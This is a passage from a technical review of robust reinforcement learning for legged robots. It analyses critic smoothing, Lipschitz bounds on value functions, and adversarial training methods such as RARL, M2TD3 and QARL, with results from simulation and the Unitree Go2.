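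The two terms together flatten narrow ripples much more than broad trends. Suppose the ripple in the earlier critic, −s² + 0.05 sin(40s), came from noisy targets. If the critic could take any shape and had data evenly spread along the line, the best compromise between the terms at λ = 0.001 would divide a wave of frequency k by 1 + 2λk². At k = 40 the divisor is 4.2, so the ripple shrinks to about a quarter of its size and its largest slope falls from 2 to 0.48. The true curve −s² moves down by only 0.004, and its slopes don't change. At s = 0.9425, the regularizer's estimate moves from −0.90 to −1.03, against a true worst case of −1.09. At s = 1.021, it moves from −1.45 to −1.30, against a true worst case of −1.26.

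The penalty smooths out real drops in value along with small fluctuations in the estimate. Suppose the true value is 10 up to the point where a robot tips over and 0 beyond it. The same λ spreads the drop over a distance of roughly 0.05 on each side. A state 0.05 short of the edge then gets a value of 8.4 instead of 10, and a state 0.05 past it gets 1.6 instead of 0. On the safe side, the lower value is a crude form of caution and may help, since the nearby-state target doesn't account for an edge further away than ε. Past the edge, the critic overestimates the value of states in which the robot is already falling.

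### How steep the true value can be

Smoothing makes sense only if the true worst-case value is itself fairly smooth. Chen, Liu and Katz give a condition under which it is. Suppose the reward changes by at most L_R per unit of distance between states, and one step of the dynamics multiplies the distance between two states by at most L_T. If γL_T is below 1, the Lipschitz constant of the robust value function is at most

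L_R / (1 − γL_T)

The proof follows what one robust backup does to steepness. Start with any value function whose Lipschitz constant is L, and two states a distance d apart:

1. Their immediate rewards differ by at most L_R d.
2. Their next states are at most L_T d apart.
3. The adversary may shift each next state by up to ε. Any shift that it uses on one next state is also allowed on the other, and equal shifts leave the distance between them unchanged. The two minimum values therefore differ by at most L × L_T d.
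4. After discounting, the new values differ by at most (L_R + γL_T L)d.

A table that starts at zero has L = 0. One backup raises L to at most L_R, the next to at most L_R(1 + γL_T), and so on. If γL_T is below 1, this sum converges to the bound, L_R/(1 − γL_T). Repeated backups converge to the true robust values, so those values satisfy the same bound. The bound does not depend on the radius ε, so a stronger adversary of this kind does not increase it.

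For a fixed policy, L_R and L_T must account for how the policy's action changes with the state, because two nearby states can lead to different actions. For ordinary values, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives the stretching factor as L_s + L_π L_a, where L_s is how strongly the next state depends on the current one, L_a is how strongly it depends on the action, and L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant.

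This formula adds the size of the policy's effect even when the policy is correcting an error. Suppose a tilt x becomes 1.065x + 0.1a after action a, and the policy chooses a = −2x. The tilt shrinks to 0.865x, but the formula gives 1.065 + 0.2 = 1.265. A system can therefore be stable and still fail this version of the condition.

### A margin of one percent

At γ = 0.99, the condition requires L_T to be below 1.0101, so one step may stretch distances by at most about 1%. The bound grows quickly as L_T approaches this limit, from about 9 times L_R when L_T is 0.9 to 100 times when L_T is 1 and 10,000 times when L_T is 1.01.

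Physical systems easily exceed this margin. For example, in a one-metre pole with all its weight at the top and no control, gravity multiplies a growing tilt by about 1.065 every fiftieth of a second, a common control interval for walking robots.

A good controller might limit such growth, but trained ones often don't. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how fast two almost identical starts drift apart under trained policies. They displaced simulated robots by 0.0001, ran them for 1,000 steps, and calculated the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of the growth per step. An exponent above −ln 0.99 (about 0.01) means γL_T is above 1. Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment, produced an exponent of 0.161 on Walker Walk, where distances grew by about 17% per step, and 0.034 on Cheetah Run, where they grew by about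 3%. SAC brought nearby starts together on the simple cart-and-pole tasks, but its exponents were positive on all the walking and running tasks.

With no actions, the exponent was zero in every task, so the policies caused the growth. Young and Pugeault then trained Dreamer to keep its predicted futures close together. This lowered the exponent on Walker Walk, but only to 0.141, about fourteen times the limit.

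Above the limit, a value function can be infinitely steep. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, give a one-dimensional example in which the state s is multiplied by a fixed factor at each step until it reaches 1, and each step has a cost of |s|. With a factor of 1.1 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted cost is zero when starting at exactly zero, about 54 when starting at 0.001, and still about 26 when starting at 0.000001. The average slope between zero and the starting point therefore grows without bound as the starting point approaches zero. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, prove that the value function is Lipschitz below the limit but may have only a weaker form of continuity above it.

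Harder and Peitz also show that adding a little Gaussian noise to the state at every step makes the value function differentiable, but its slopes can remain very large. Their gradient formula implies that the slope can still reach about 4,000 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and values lie between 0 and 100.

Another way to meet the condition is to lower γ. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) reports that γ = 0.95 kept the value function Lipschitz in drone-racing and highway-driving tasks, and that larger values could cause jumps and destabilize learning. At γ = 0.95, the condition allows the dynamics to stretch distances by about 5% per step. But a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 0.6% of its full value, so at 50 steps per second, a fall two seconds away barely affects the critic's estimate.

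Contacts can violate the condition at any useful discount factor. Banjanin and Burden (2017), in *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems*, simulated a two-legged robot landing and taking off. For landing, the best achievable value had a kink where both feet touched down together. A kink is compatible with a Lipschitz bound because the slopes on both sides are finite. For takeoff, the value jumped because the force in one leg changed abruptly when the other foot left the ground first, and no finite L_T is large enough at a jump.

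A robot with a regular gait reaches such states repeatedly, even though they are rare among randomly chosen states. A trotting quadruped lands its feet in diagonal pairs, and a bounding one lands its front feet together and then its rear feet. Banjanin and Burden point out that if n contacts begin almost together in each of k cycles, their possible orders can divide the states into as many as (n!)ᵏ regions with different behaviour. For two feet over ten cycles, that is up to 1,024 regions.

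Chen and colleagues acknowledge that impacts make the dynamics discontinuous. They therefore penalize slopes only at states the robot visits and assume the dynamics are smooth near those states, which is a weaker assumption than the one behind the bound. The bound's assumption is also sufficient but not necessary. If every state earns the same reward, for example, the value function is flat under any dynamics. For walking robots, the theory doesn't show that the true value is smooth or indicate how large λ should be, so the case for smoothing has to rest on experiments.

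### ELVEn-SAC

ELVEn-SAC changes SC-SAC in two ways. The critic's target uses the critic's value at the corner FGSM picks, instead of the regularizer's linear estimate. The critic's loss also adds a penalty on the squared difference between the value at a state and the value at that corner.

If the slopes add up to 200 and ε is 0.005, the two values differ by about 1, so the squared-difference penalty is also about 1. Halving the slopes cuts the penalty to a quarter. For a small box, this penalty is roughly ε² times the one in PPO-PGDLC. Doubling ε therefore strengthens the adversary and also quadruples the smoothing, unless the engineer lowers the penalty's weight to compensate. In PPO-PGDLC, the adversary's strength and the amount of smoothing are set separately. But the squared difference takes less computation to train on, because the program can hold the corner fixed and compare two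 ordinary outputs of the critic, while a penalty on the gradient itself requires differentiating the gradient again.

Chen, Liu and Katz trained policies on four MuJoCo tasks with four random seeds each, then tested them in 121 simulators that combined different masses and frictions. They scored each method by what they called ρ-robustness, the lowest average return among all the simulators within a distance ρ of the nominal one. Distance is the number of steps on the grid of masses and frictions.

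ELVEn-SAC scored 36% higher than SC-SAC on Hopper (1,943 against 1,426) but 11% lower on HalfCheetah (6,041 against 6,809). Few of the differences between methods were statistically significant. The results are weak evidence either for or against the method, because a test with four seeds can detect only very consistent effects. In a rank test of four runs against four, a difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

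### PPO-PGDLC on Cartpole and Ant

Chen and colleagues trained PPO-PGDLC with λ set to 0.001 on both tasks, using 1.2 million transitions on Cartpole and 30 million on Ant. They compared it with the same PGD search without the penalty, which isolates the effect of smoothing when an adversary is present.

The 2026 paper also changed the definition of ρ-robustness from the lowest average return among all simulators within a distance of ρ to the lowest among those at exactly ρ. At ρ = 5, this covers the 40 settings on the edge of the grid instead of all 121. Under the 2024 definition, the score can never rise as ρ grows, because a larger radius still includes every simulator from the smaller one. The 2026 score can rise, as it did on Ant, where PPO with the regularizer and ε = 0.001 scored 5,554 at ρ = 0 and 5,801 at ρ = 1. Scores for the same ρ in the two papers therefore measure different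 things.

The table gives the results on Ant. Ordinary PPO scored 6,340 in the nominal simulator and 4,005 at ρ = 5, where mass or friction differs from nominal by 80%.

| ε | Smoothed critic, nominal | Smoothed critic, ρ = 5 | Unsmoothed critic, ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7,011 | 4,041 | 3,904 |
| 0.003 | 6,985 | 4,223 | 3,764 |
| 0.005 | 5,822 | 3,668 | 3,497 |
| 0.007 | 6,942 | 3,899 | 266 |
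| 0.01 | 3,076 | 2,124 | 153 |

Smoothing had its clearest effect at ε = 0.007, where the unsmoothed methods collapsed but PPO-PGDLC had a higher nominal return than ordinary PPO. At ε = 0.01, smoothing reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Chen and colleagues argue that smoothing the critic helps by making the worst-case estimate less pessimistic.

The pattern is less consistent at smaller radii. The nominal return drops by more than 1,000 at ε = 0.005 and recovers at 0.007, which looks like variation between seeds. Chen and colleagues write that smoothing improved on both unsmoothed methods at every distance when ε was 0.005 or less. But at ε = 0.005, they report a nominal return of 6,112 for the regularizer with an unsmoothed critic, higher than PPO-PGDLC's 5,822.

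Chen and colleagues report that PPO-PGDLC beat PPO by an average of 9.9% across the six distances on Ant. That figure uses the best of five ε settings for PPO-PGDLC at each distance, while PPO had only one setting. The advantage was 11% in the nominal simulator and 5% at ρ = 5. At ρ = 5, PPO-PGDLC with ε = 0.003 kept 60% of its nominal return, and PPO kept 63%. So the PPO-PGDLC policies on Ant seem to have been better overall rather than less sensitive to changes in mass and friction.

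Cartpole gives better evidence of robustness, since every method scored close to the maximum of about 500 in the nominal simulator at ε = 0.003. At ρ = 5, PPO-PGDLC then scored 357, the unsmoothed PGD version 333, the regularizer 241 and PPO 223. But at ε = 0.005, PPO-PGDLC scored only 143 at ρ = 5, well below PPO. Its nominal score was still 488, so an engineer who chose ε by nominal return would have had little warning of the drop.

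### The Unitree Go2 in simulation

Chen and colleagues then trained controllers for the Unitree Go2, a commercial quadruped, to trot and to bound. Each observation has 70 numbers, but only 27 describe the robot's orientation and the positions and speeds of its joints. The rest are commands, clock signals and the robot's previous actions. The program stopped the adversary from altering these, because they come from the controller and the environment can't disturb them. The researchers set ε to 0.001 and tried four values of λ.

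To check that the penalty worked, they calculated upper limits on how steep each network was within 0.001 of each of 250 states from a trotting robot.

| λ | Critic steepness | Actor steepness |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 5.30 | 56.7 |
| 0.00005 | 2.24 | 52.8 |
| 0.0001 | 1.43 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.42 | 47.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 41.1 |

The critic's steepness fell by between 58% and 97%. The actor's also fell, by between 7% and 28%, although the loss contains no penalty on the actor. This is likely because the actor learns from advantages computed with the critic, so a smoother critic gives nearby states more similar training signals.

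Smoother networks did not reliably make the robot more robust. Chen and colleagues tested each policy in 49 simulators, with up to 4.5 kg added to or removed from the torso and friction scaled by 0.4 to 2.5. The table shows the average reward in the nominal simulator and the lowest average reward among the most altered simulators (ρ = 3).

| λ | Bounding, nominal | Bounding, ρ = 3 | Trotting, nominal | Trotting, ρ = 3 |
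|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 11.3 | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.4 |
| 0.00005 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| 0.0001 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.001 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| 0.01 | 13.5 | 9.1 | 15.7 | 11.7 |

The best weight λ depended on the gait. For bounding, λ = 0.001 gave the highest score at every distance except the largest, where it scored 3.1 compared with PPO's 9.0. For trotting, the same weight gave the lowest score at every distance, and λ = 0.00005 did best near nominal.

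Chen and colleagues count PPO-PGDLC as better than PPO in seven of eight comparisons, which cover two gaits at four distances each. This count again allows the weight λ to differ between comparisons. With one weight throughout, PPO-PGDLC beats PPO in at most six of the eight, and with λ = 0.0001 it does so in only one. At the largest distance, where robustness matters most, seven of the eight smoothed policies did worse than PPO. The eighth, bounding with λ = 0.01, was better by less than 0.1.

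The scores also don't rise or fall steadily with λ. For bounding, λ = 0.0001 was worse than PPO at every distance, while weights half as large and ten times as large beat PPO near nominal. If the amount of smoothing controlled robustness, the scores should change more gradually. Part of the difference between the rows may be luck in training.

### The Go2 with a payload

For the hardware tests, Chen and colleagues chose λ = 0.00005, the weight that gave the smoothest actions and best velocity tracking in the nominal simulator. They ran the policy without further training on a real Go2 carrying 2 kg or 4 kg, and compared it with PPO at three commanded trotting speeds. They measured action change as the average difference between consecutive joint commands, summed over the twelve joints, and tracking error as the difference between the commanded velocity and the robot's own velocity estimate.

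| Payload | Speed (m/s) | Action change, PPO | Action change, PPO-PGDLC | Tracking error (m/s), PPO | Tracking error (m/s), PPO-PGDLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 0.6 | 4.50 | 4.31 | 0.242 | 0.258 |
| 2 kg | 0.8 | 4.76 | 4.49 | 0.354 | 0.306 |
| 2 kg | 1.0 | 5.07 | 4.69 | 0.411 | 0.396 |
| 4 kg | 0.6 | 4.84 | 4.50 | 0.432 | 0.473 |
| 4 kg | 0.8 | 5.07 | 4.69 | 0.517 | 0.584 |
| 4 kg | 1.0 | 5.42 | 4.91 | 0.668 | 0.526 |

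PPO-PGDLC changed its actions less in all six conditions, by 4% to 9%. A second measure, which picks up rapid back-and-forth corrections, was lower in five of the six. The differences are modest but consistent, and smoother commands should reduce wear on the motors.

The policy tracked velocity better than PPO in three conditions and worse in three, with an average error of 0.42 m/s against PPO's 0.44. The largest improvement came in the hardest condition, 4 kg at 1 m/s, where the error was a fifth lower. With the same payload at the two lower speeds, the error was about a tenth higher. Without a measure of how much results varied between trials, it is hard to tell whether any of these differences would recur. The tests show that the policy transfers to the real robot and moves it more smoothly, but not that it copes better with extra weight.

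### The adversary or the smoothing

Flattening the critic reduces how much an adversary can lower the value estimate. If smoothing shrinks the critic's slopes by 90%, the regularizer also subtracts 90% less. FGSM and PGD search the same flattened critic, so they find smaller drops in value too.

Based on the Go2 measurements, an adversary with ε = 0.001 could lower a next-state value by at most 0.0053, given the steepness limit of PPO's critic. This maximum falls to 0.0022 at λ = 0.00005 and to 0.00018 at λ = 0.01, about a thirtieth of PPO's figure. Some of the deduction that smoothing removes was false and some reflected real danger, but the measurements can't separate the two. With enough smoothing, PPO-PGDLC becomes almost the same as ordinary PPO with a smooth critic.

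The experiments therefore lack a comparison with PPO that has a smoothed critic and no adversary. The baselines on Cartpole and Ant are PPO and two adversarial versions with unsmoothed critics, and the only baseline on the Go2 is PPO. If the missing version did as well as PPO-PGDLC, the worst-case search would be unnecessary. The Ant results make this a serious possibility, because PPO-PGDLC did best with the two smallest values of ε and already had an advantage in the nominal simulator. Smoothing might simply help a critic learn from noisy returns.

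The hypothesis about early errors also remains open, because Chen and colleagues kept λ constant throughout training. If false slopes harm the policy early in training, a penalty that fades as the critic improves should protect the policy at first and later let the critic fit the true slopes again. But if the penalty helps mainly by weakening the adversary, the collapse could return when the penalty is removed late in training.

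### Smoothing the policy instead

Most work on smoothness in robot learning constrains the actor, which directly limits how sharply the policy reacts to a false sensor reading. Smoothing the critic does not impose this limit. On the Go2, the actor kept 72% of its original steepness even under the heaviest critic penalty.

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, built networks that can't exceed a chosen Lipschitz constant, whatever weights training produces, and tested them on swinging up a pendulum. An ordinary policy switched abruptly between full torque in one direction and the other. A policy with a Lipschitz limit of 4 switched more gradually and scored almost as well (−157, compared with −153 for the ordinary policy). When the readings were delayed by a tenth of a second, the limited policy could still hold the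 pendulum upright, but the ordinary one could not. A limit of 3 harmed performance, probably because the best policy for this task contains sharp switches.

How the network enforces the limit also matters. Spectral normalization, the most common method, rescales each layer so that it can't lengthen any input, which limits the whole network too. The network's actual steepness usually falls well below this limit, because the directions that different layers preserve best rarely line up. In Pong, networks with spectral normalization and a permitted steepness of 20 reached a measured steepness of only 6 and lost badly, with an average score of −18.7. A newer design, the Sandwich layer, reached 12.4 under the same limit and scored 20.2 out of a possible 21. With a limit of 10, it scored 19.5, and making it lose took an attack more than ten times as large as for an ordinary network.

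Barbara and colleagues did not test on robots, but work on humanoids uses both approaches. *DAMP* (2026) adds to PPO a penalty on the policy's gradient, the direct counterpart of the critic penalty in PPO-PGDLC. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) replaces the gradient penalty with spectral normalization because the penalty's extra gradient calculations use a lot of GPU memory. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier humanoid work used such constraints mainly to reduce oscillation, a narrower goal than robustness to changed dynamics.

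If smooth motion is the only goal, explicit limits on motion may work better than a gradient penalty. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a simulated humanoid. With a basic smoothness reward, the rate of change of upper-body actions was 4.57. The gradient penalty cut it to 1.76, and explicit limits on joint speed, acceleration, torque and action rate cut it to 0.65. Panchal and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz penalty limits sensitivity everywhere but doesn't enforce any physical limit. They set looser limits for the lower body because the legs have to react quickly to uneven ground while the torso stays steady.

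A single smoothing weight has the same drawback in a critic, because the value should be flat in mid-stride and steep near a fall. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* addresses this in the actor by training a second network to set the permitted steepness in each situation. On a Unitree Go1, the policy moved more smoothly and tracked commanded velocities better than the baselines. A critic with such a limit could stay steep near a fall and smooth out small fluctuations elsewhere, but the second network would also have to learn which states are dangerous while the critic is still inaccurate.

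## Trained adversaries and limits on their strength during training

The methods described so far search the critic's estimates around one state for the worst case. Another approach is to train an adversary, a second network that disturbs the robot in the simulator, which then computes the consequences. Any fall the adversary causes happens in the simulation, so it can't be an artifact of a false slope in the critic. But the policy and the adversary have to learn at the same time, and the adversary usually has the easier task early in training.

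### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats a modelling error as an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like a force opposing the foot's motion. An adversary that can push the robot may therefore imitate many modelling errors without an engineer having to list them. The engineer chooses where the adversary pushes. It pushes the foot on Hopper, the torso and both feet on HalfCheetah, and all four feet on Ant.

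At each step the agent and the adversary both observe the state. The agent takes an action, the adversary applies a force, and the agent receives a reward r while the adversary receives −r. Such a game is called zero-sum because the two rewards always cancel. The aim is to find

max over π of min over ν of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where π is the agent's policy and ν is the adversary's. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains them in turns:

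1. Start both networks with random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes, and update the agent to increase the return.
3. Hold the agent fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary to reduce the return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for 500 rounds in most tasks.

The adversary has to keep learning because an agent that trains against a fixed one can overfit to its pushes. The maximum force serves the same purpose as ε in the nearby-state methods. Apart from sampling noise, the return under a trained adversary can't be lower than the true worst case, since a better adversary might do more damage. A half-trained adversary therefore overestimates the worst-case return, whereas a minimum over noisy critic estimates tends to underestimate it.

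Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. Even without pushes at test time, RARL had a higher mean return than ordinary training on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d. On Walker2d, the best RARL policy scored 5,854, against 5,418 for the best ordinary one. The improvement is surprising for a worst-case method. The pushes may have taken the agent to useful states that it would not have reached otherwise.

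RARL policies also lost less reward when Pinto and colleagues changed the robot's mass and friction. The adversary timed its pushes to exploit a weakness that random pushes would rarely expose. When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the pole would fall unless the cart went even faster.

### Searching for the worst simulator settings

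An adversary can also choose the simulator's parameters. In HalfCheetah, a policy trained with ordinary methods at one friction setting scored about 10,200 at that setting but −340 at the worst friction between 0.1 and 4. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues developed M2TD3 to find such worst-case settings during training (*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, 2022). M2TD3 builds on TD3, which is similar to SAC, but its actor always takes the same action in a given state.

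M2TD3 gives the critic the simulator settings ω as an extra input, so Q(s, a, ω) estimates the return if those settings apply for the whole episode. Training works as follows:

1. Draw settings ω for an episode, run it, and store each transition together with ω.
2. Move the critic towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′), ω), with the same ω on both sides.
3. At every second step, use the critic to estimate the policy's average value under each of five candidate settings, and select the lowest.
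4. Update the actor to raise the value under that candidate, and move the candidate in the direction that lowers it.
5. Replace a candidate with a random one if it gets too close to another or is the worst less than 5% of the time.

A single candidate could get stuck in a local minimum, and the policy might then learn to cope with slippery floors but still fail on sticky ones. On HalfCheetah, the friction with the lowest measured return kept switching among 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. The selected candidates were near 0.1 and 4.0 early on and around 0.5 later, so the search roughly followed the changes.

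Unlike the robust Bellman backup, the critic's target in step 2 contains no minimum over settings. If the critic picks the wrong candidate, the actor gets a poor update, but the mistake doesn't enter the next round of targets. The search also covers only one to three parameters in these tasks, so the critic has few slopes to get wrong, but the policy is protected only against errors in those parameters.

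The search still needs a reasonably accurate critic. Tanabe and colleagues point out that the search can't find the worst settings if the critic has had too little training across the range. Their program therefore draws settings uniformly for the first 100,000 steps, as domain randomization would, and then concentrates on the candidates.

### When the adversary learns faster than the robot

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that when a system is hard to stabilize, as a walking robot is, knocking it over is easier than teaching it to stay up. They warn that too strong an adversary can bias the training data and even make the policy less robust. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps and the adversary knocks the robot over at step 50. If the robot can't get up, 90% of the episode's stored transitions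 show it lying on the floor. Those transitions contain almost no information about how to walk, even though the critic can learn their values accurately.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Walker-Run, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The robot's states, sampled at 50,000 training steps under an unrestricted adversary, were widely scattered and skewed towards a low torso, poor upright posture and almost no forward speed.

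Training can also get stuck after the robot has learned to survive. BARPO adjusts the adversary's strength because training against the strongest adversary can settle on policies that are robust but earn little reward. Suppose that, under the strongest adversary, a robot earns 10 by standing braced, nothing by walking slowly because it falls, and 60 by walking fast. From the braced stance, every small increase in speed lowers the return, so gradient-based training keeps the robot standing. If the adversary took part in only one episode in ten, walking slightly faster would raise the average return, and training could reach the fast walk before the adversary returned to full strength.

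The policies that did nothing in Lutter and colleagues' swing-up experiments may have been stuck in a local optimum of this kind. Even a perfect critic would not help them escape, because any small change to the policy lowers the true return.

### Instability with exact gradients

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show that alternating training can fail even when both sides know their gradients exactly. They study linear-quadratic problems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and the cost is quadratic. One example has a single state coordinate x, which becomes

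2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

after the agent's action u and the adversary's action w. The agent pays x² + u² − 2.0736w² per step and tries to keep the total low, while the adversary tries to raise it. The last term charges the adversary for pushing hard. Each player uses a simple rule, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so x is multiplied by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L at each step. At the solution of the game, K is about −5.50 and L is about 0.88, and x shrinks to 36% of its size at every step.

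The starting policy needs more than stability without an adversary. With K = −4.6 and no adversary, each step shrinks x to 63% of its previous value. If the adversary trains against this fixed policy, the total cost from x = 1 rises from 37 at L = 0 to 103 at L = 2 and 513 at L = 2.4. The cost grows without limit as L approaches 2.47, where x stops shrinking, so the adversary's problem has no finite solution and its training pushes the system into instability.

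A better starting policy can still fail if the agent trains for too long in its turn. With K = −6.6, the adversary has a finite best response, L = −2.56. But if the adversary then stays fixed while the agent trains, the agent's cost falls without limit as K approaches −2.92. The fixed adversary pushes in proportion to x and incurs a penalty for every push, so the agent lowers its cost by letting x stay large. At K = −3, only the adversary's pushes keep the system stable, and without them x would grow by 35% per step.

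Zhang and colleagues prove that the policies converge to the solution of the game under two conditions. First, the starting policy must be robustly stable, meaning that the worst-case ratio of the size of the penalized signals, x and u, to the weighted size of the adversary's pushes is below 1. This ratio is 1.33 for K = −4.6, 0.95 for K = −6.6, and 0.75 at the solution. Second, the adversary must train to its best response before each agent update, and the agent must then take only one sufficiently small step. Under these conditions, every later policy also remains robustly stable.

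If the starting policy fails the test, an engineer can adjust it before training to bring the ratio below 1. From K = −4.6, this adjustment was enough for training to converge even when the agent and adversary alternated single steps. In other simulations, training from a robustly stable policy sometimes failed when the adversary took several steps per agent update without reaching its best response.

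These examples had no critic, so critic errors can't be the only cause of early failures in adversarial training. Pang and Jiang's *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Case Study in Linear Quadratic Regulation* supports this by proving that policy iteration for a linear-quadratic problem without an adversary tolerates small errors at every iteration. At least in the linear case, the order of play seems more dangerous than small learning errors.

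The result doesn't carry over directly to walking robots, where a cap on the adversary's force keeps the cost finite. But a robot policy with random weights can't stand, so it probably couldn't meet a similar condition on the starting policy. This is a reason to weaken the adversary at first, or to introduce it only after some training without it.

### Making the adversary less random over time

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, weaken the early adversary by making its choices partly random. In their algorithm, QARL, the adversary ideally chooses a push b in state s with probability proportional to

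exp(−Q(s, b)/α)

where Q(s, b) is the agent's expected return after the push and α is called the temperature. Suppose one push leaves the agent with a value of 50 and another leaves it with 40. At α = 100 the adversary picks the more harmful push 52% of the time, at α = 5 it does so 88% of the time, and at α = 1 almost always.

Training starts at a high temperature, and after each of 200 rounds the program moves it as far towards zero as two limits allow. The agent's average return in test episodes must stay above a threshold, and the distribution from which the program draws temperatures may change only a little at a time. On Hopper, where the threshold was 5, the temperature fell while the agent scored above 5 and held steady or rose when it scored below. The thresholds are low. Reddi and colleagues describe a Hopper policy that scores under 5 as catastrophically poor, so the rule prevents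 collapse but doesn't require the agent to perform well before the temperature falls.

The starting temperature averages 0.05, which is low compared with the values in these tasks. Rewards are usually no more than 1 per step, so values can approach 100. At α = 0.05, a difference of just 0.1 in value between two pushes makes the worse one seven times as likely. If the adversary followed the formula accurately, it would be far from random even at the start. Its early pushes may be mild largely because its own critic is untrained.

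Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with SAC and several adversarial methods on 15 simulated tasks, with ten seeds each. The table shows the average change relative to SAC. Robustness is the return when properties such as mass and friction change. The force curriculum uses QARL's scheduling rule but raises the adversary's maximum force instead of lowering its temperature.

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
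|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The force curriculum's poor result suggests that starting gently isn't enough. An adversary with a low force limit lets the agent practice only against weak pushes. A partly random adversary can push hard from the beginning, but often in ineffective directions, so the agent's early training is closer to domain randomization with strong disturbances.

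In another test, a simulated quadruped had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it from the side. The RARL policy failed, but the QARL policy learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others. That policy still reached the goal in winds four times as strong as those in training. Reddi and colleagues ended an episode whenever the robot flipped over, because it could rarely recover and the remaining steps would have filled the stored data with useless transitions.

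The speed of the schedule also matters. When Reddi and colleagues allowed only very small changes in temperature, the adversary was still partly random at the end of training. When they allowed large ones, its behaviour changed too abruptly for the agent to adapt.

### Sharing the weight among candidate settings

Tanabe and colleagues found that domain randomization sometimes achieved a better worst-case return than M2TD3 in tasks where the return varied little across the settings. They suspect that the max-min problem is harder to optimize than an average. SoftM2TD3, a gentler version of M2TD3, therefore trains the actor on all five candidate settings at once, each weighted by how often it has recently been the worst.

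Each of the five candidates starts with a weight of 20%, so the actor at first maximizes a plain average over five random settings, much as in domain randomization. If one candidate stays the worst, its weight rises to 80% and the other four weights fall to 5% each. The program then replaces those four candidates with random settings and resets their weights, which brings the worst candidate back to 50%. From then on, its weight moves between 50% and 80%, so the actor never trains on the worst case alone.

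The weights shift faster after short episodes. A weight takes about 1,400 actor updates to go from 20% to 80% if the last episode ran for 1,000 steps, but about 140 if it ended after 100 steps. Tanabe and colleagues chose this rule because a short episode is a sign of harmful settings. But an untrained robot falls quickly in any setting, so the weights can shift fastest at the start, when the critic is least able to tell which setting is worst.

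This doesn't seem to have done much harm. M2TD3 and SoftM2TD3 tended to have better worst-case returns than domain randomization early in training, even in tasks where all three finished with similar returns. This is evidence against the idea that worst-case training always suffers most before the critic converges. It probably helps that the critic trains on the whole range of settings before the program concentrates on the worst ones, and that the critic's targets don't contain the worst-case minimum.

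### Limiting the cost per unit of force

*Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a walking policy against a network that chooses external forces based on the robot's current state. The aim is to push the robot into the most unstable states it can still recover from. Random pushes rarely do this, because the same push may be harmless in mid-stance but make the robot fall while a foot is in the air.

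An upper bound on the ratio of the robot's cost to the intensity of the forces on it is meant to keep the joint training stable. The idea comes from H-infinity control, and the ratio resembles the one in the linear-quadratic example. If the bound is 2, a push of intensity 1 that causes a cost of 5 violates it, but a push of intensity 10 that causes a cost of 15 does not. The bound therefore gives more weight to small pushes with large effects than to strong pushes that would upset any robot.

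A force cap would either allow both pushes or exclude the stronger one, regardless of how the robot coped. The ratio adjusts to the size of the push, but it also permits more damage from strong pushes, so a policy can satisfy the bound and still fall after a hard push.

Long and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on real quadrupeds, both in ordinary walking and in a harder task where the robot walks only on its hind legs. Because of the hardware tests, this remedy has the most direct evidence of transfer. Those tests are weaker evidence about early training, since a finished policy could work whether or not the bound had prevented a collapse during training.

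### Leaving part of the reward within reach

A disturbance that is harmless on open ground may make the task impossible on a narrow bridge. If the robot has to cross the bridge, an adversary with a fixed strength is either too weak on the open ground or too strong on the bridge. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore adjust the strength of the attack to the robot's situation. An attack is permitted only if the best policy under that attack could still earn at least

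Q_worst + α(Q_nominal − Q_worst)

where Q_nominal is the best achievable value without an attack and Q_worst is the best achievable value under the strongest attack. Here α is the share of the gap that must remain achievable, not a temperature. If the two values are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to earn 68.

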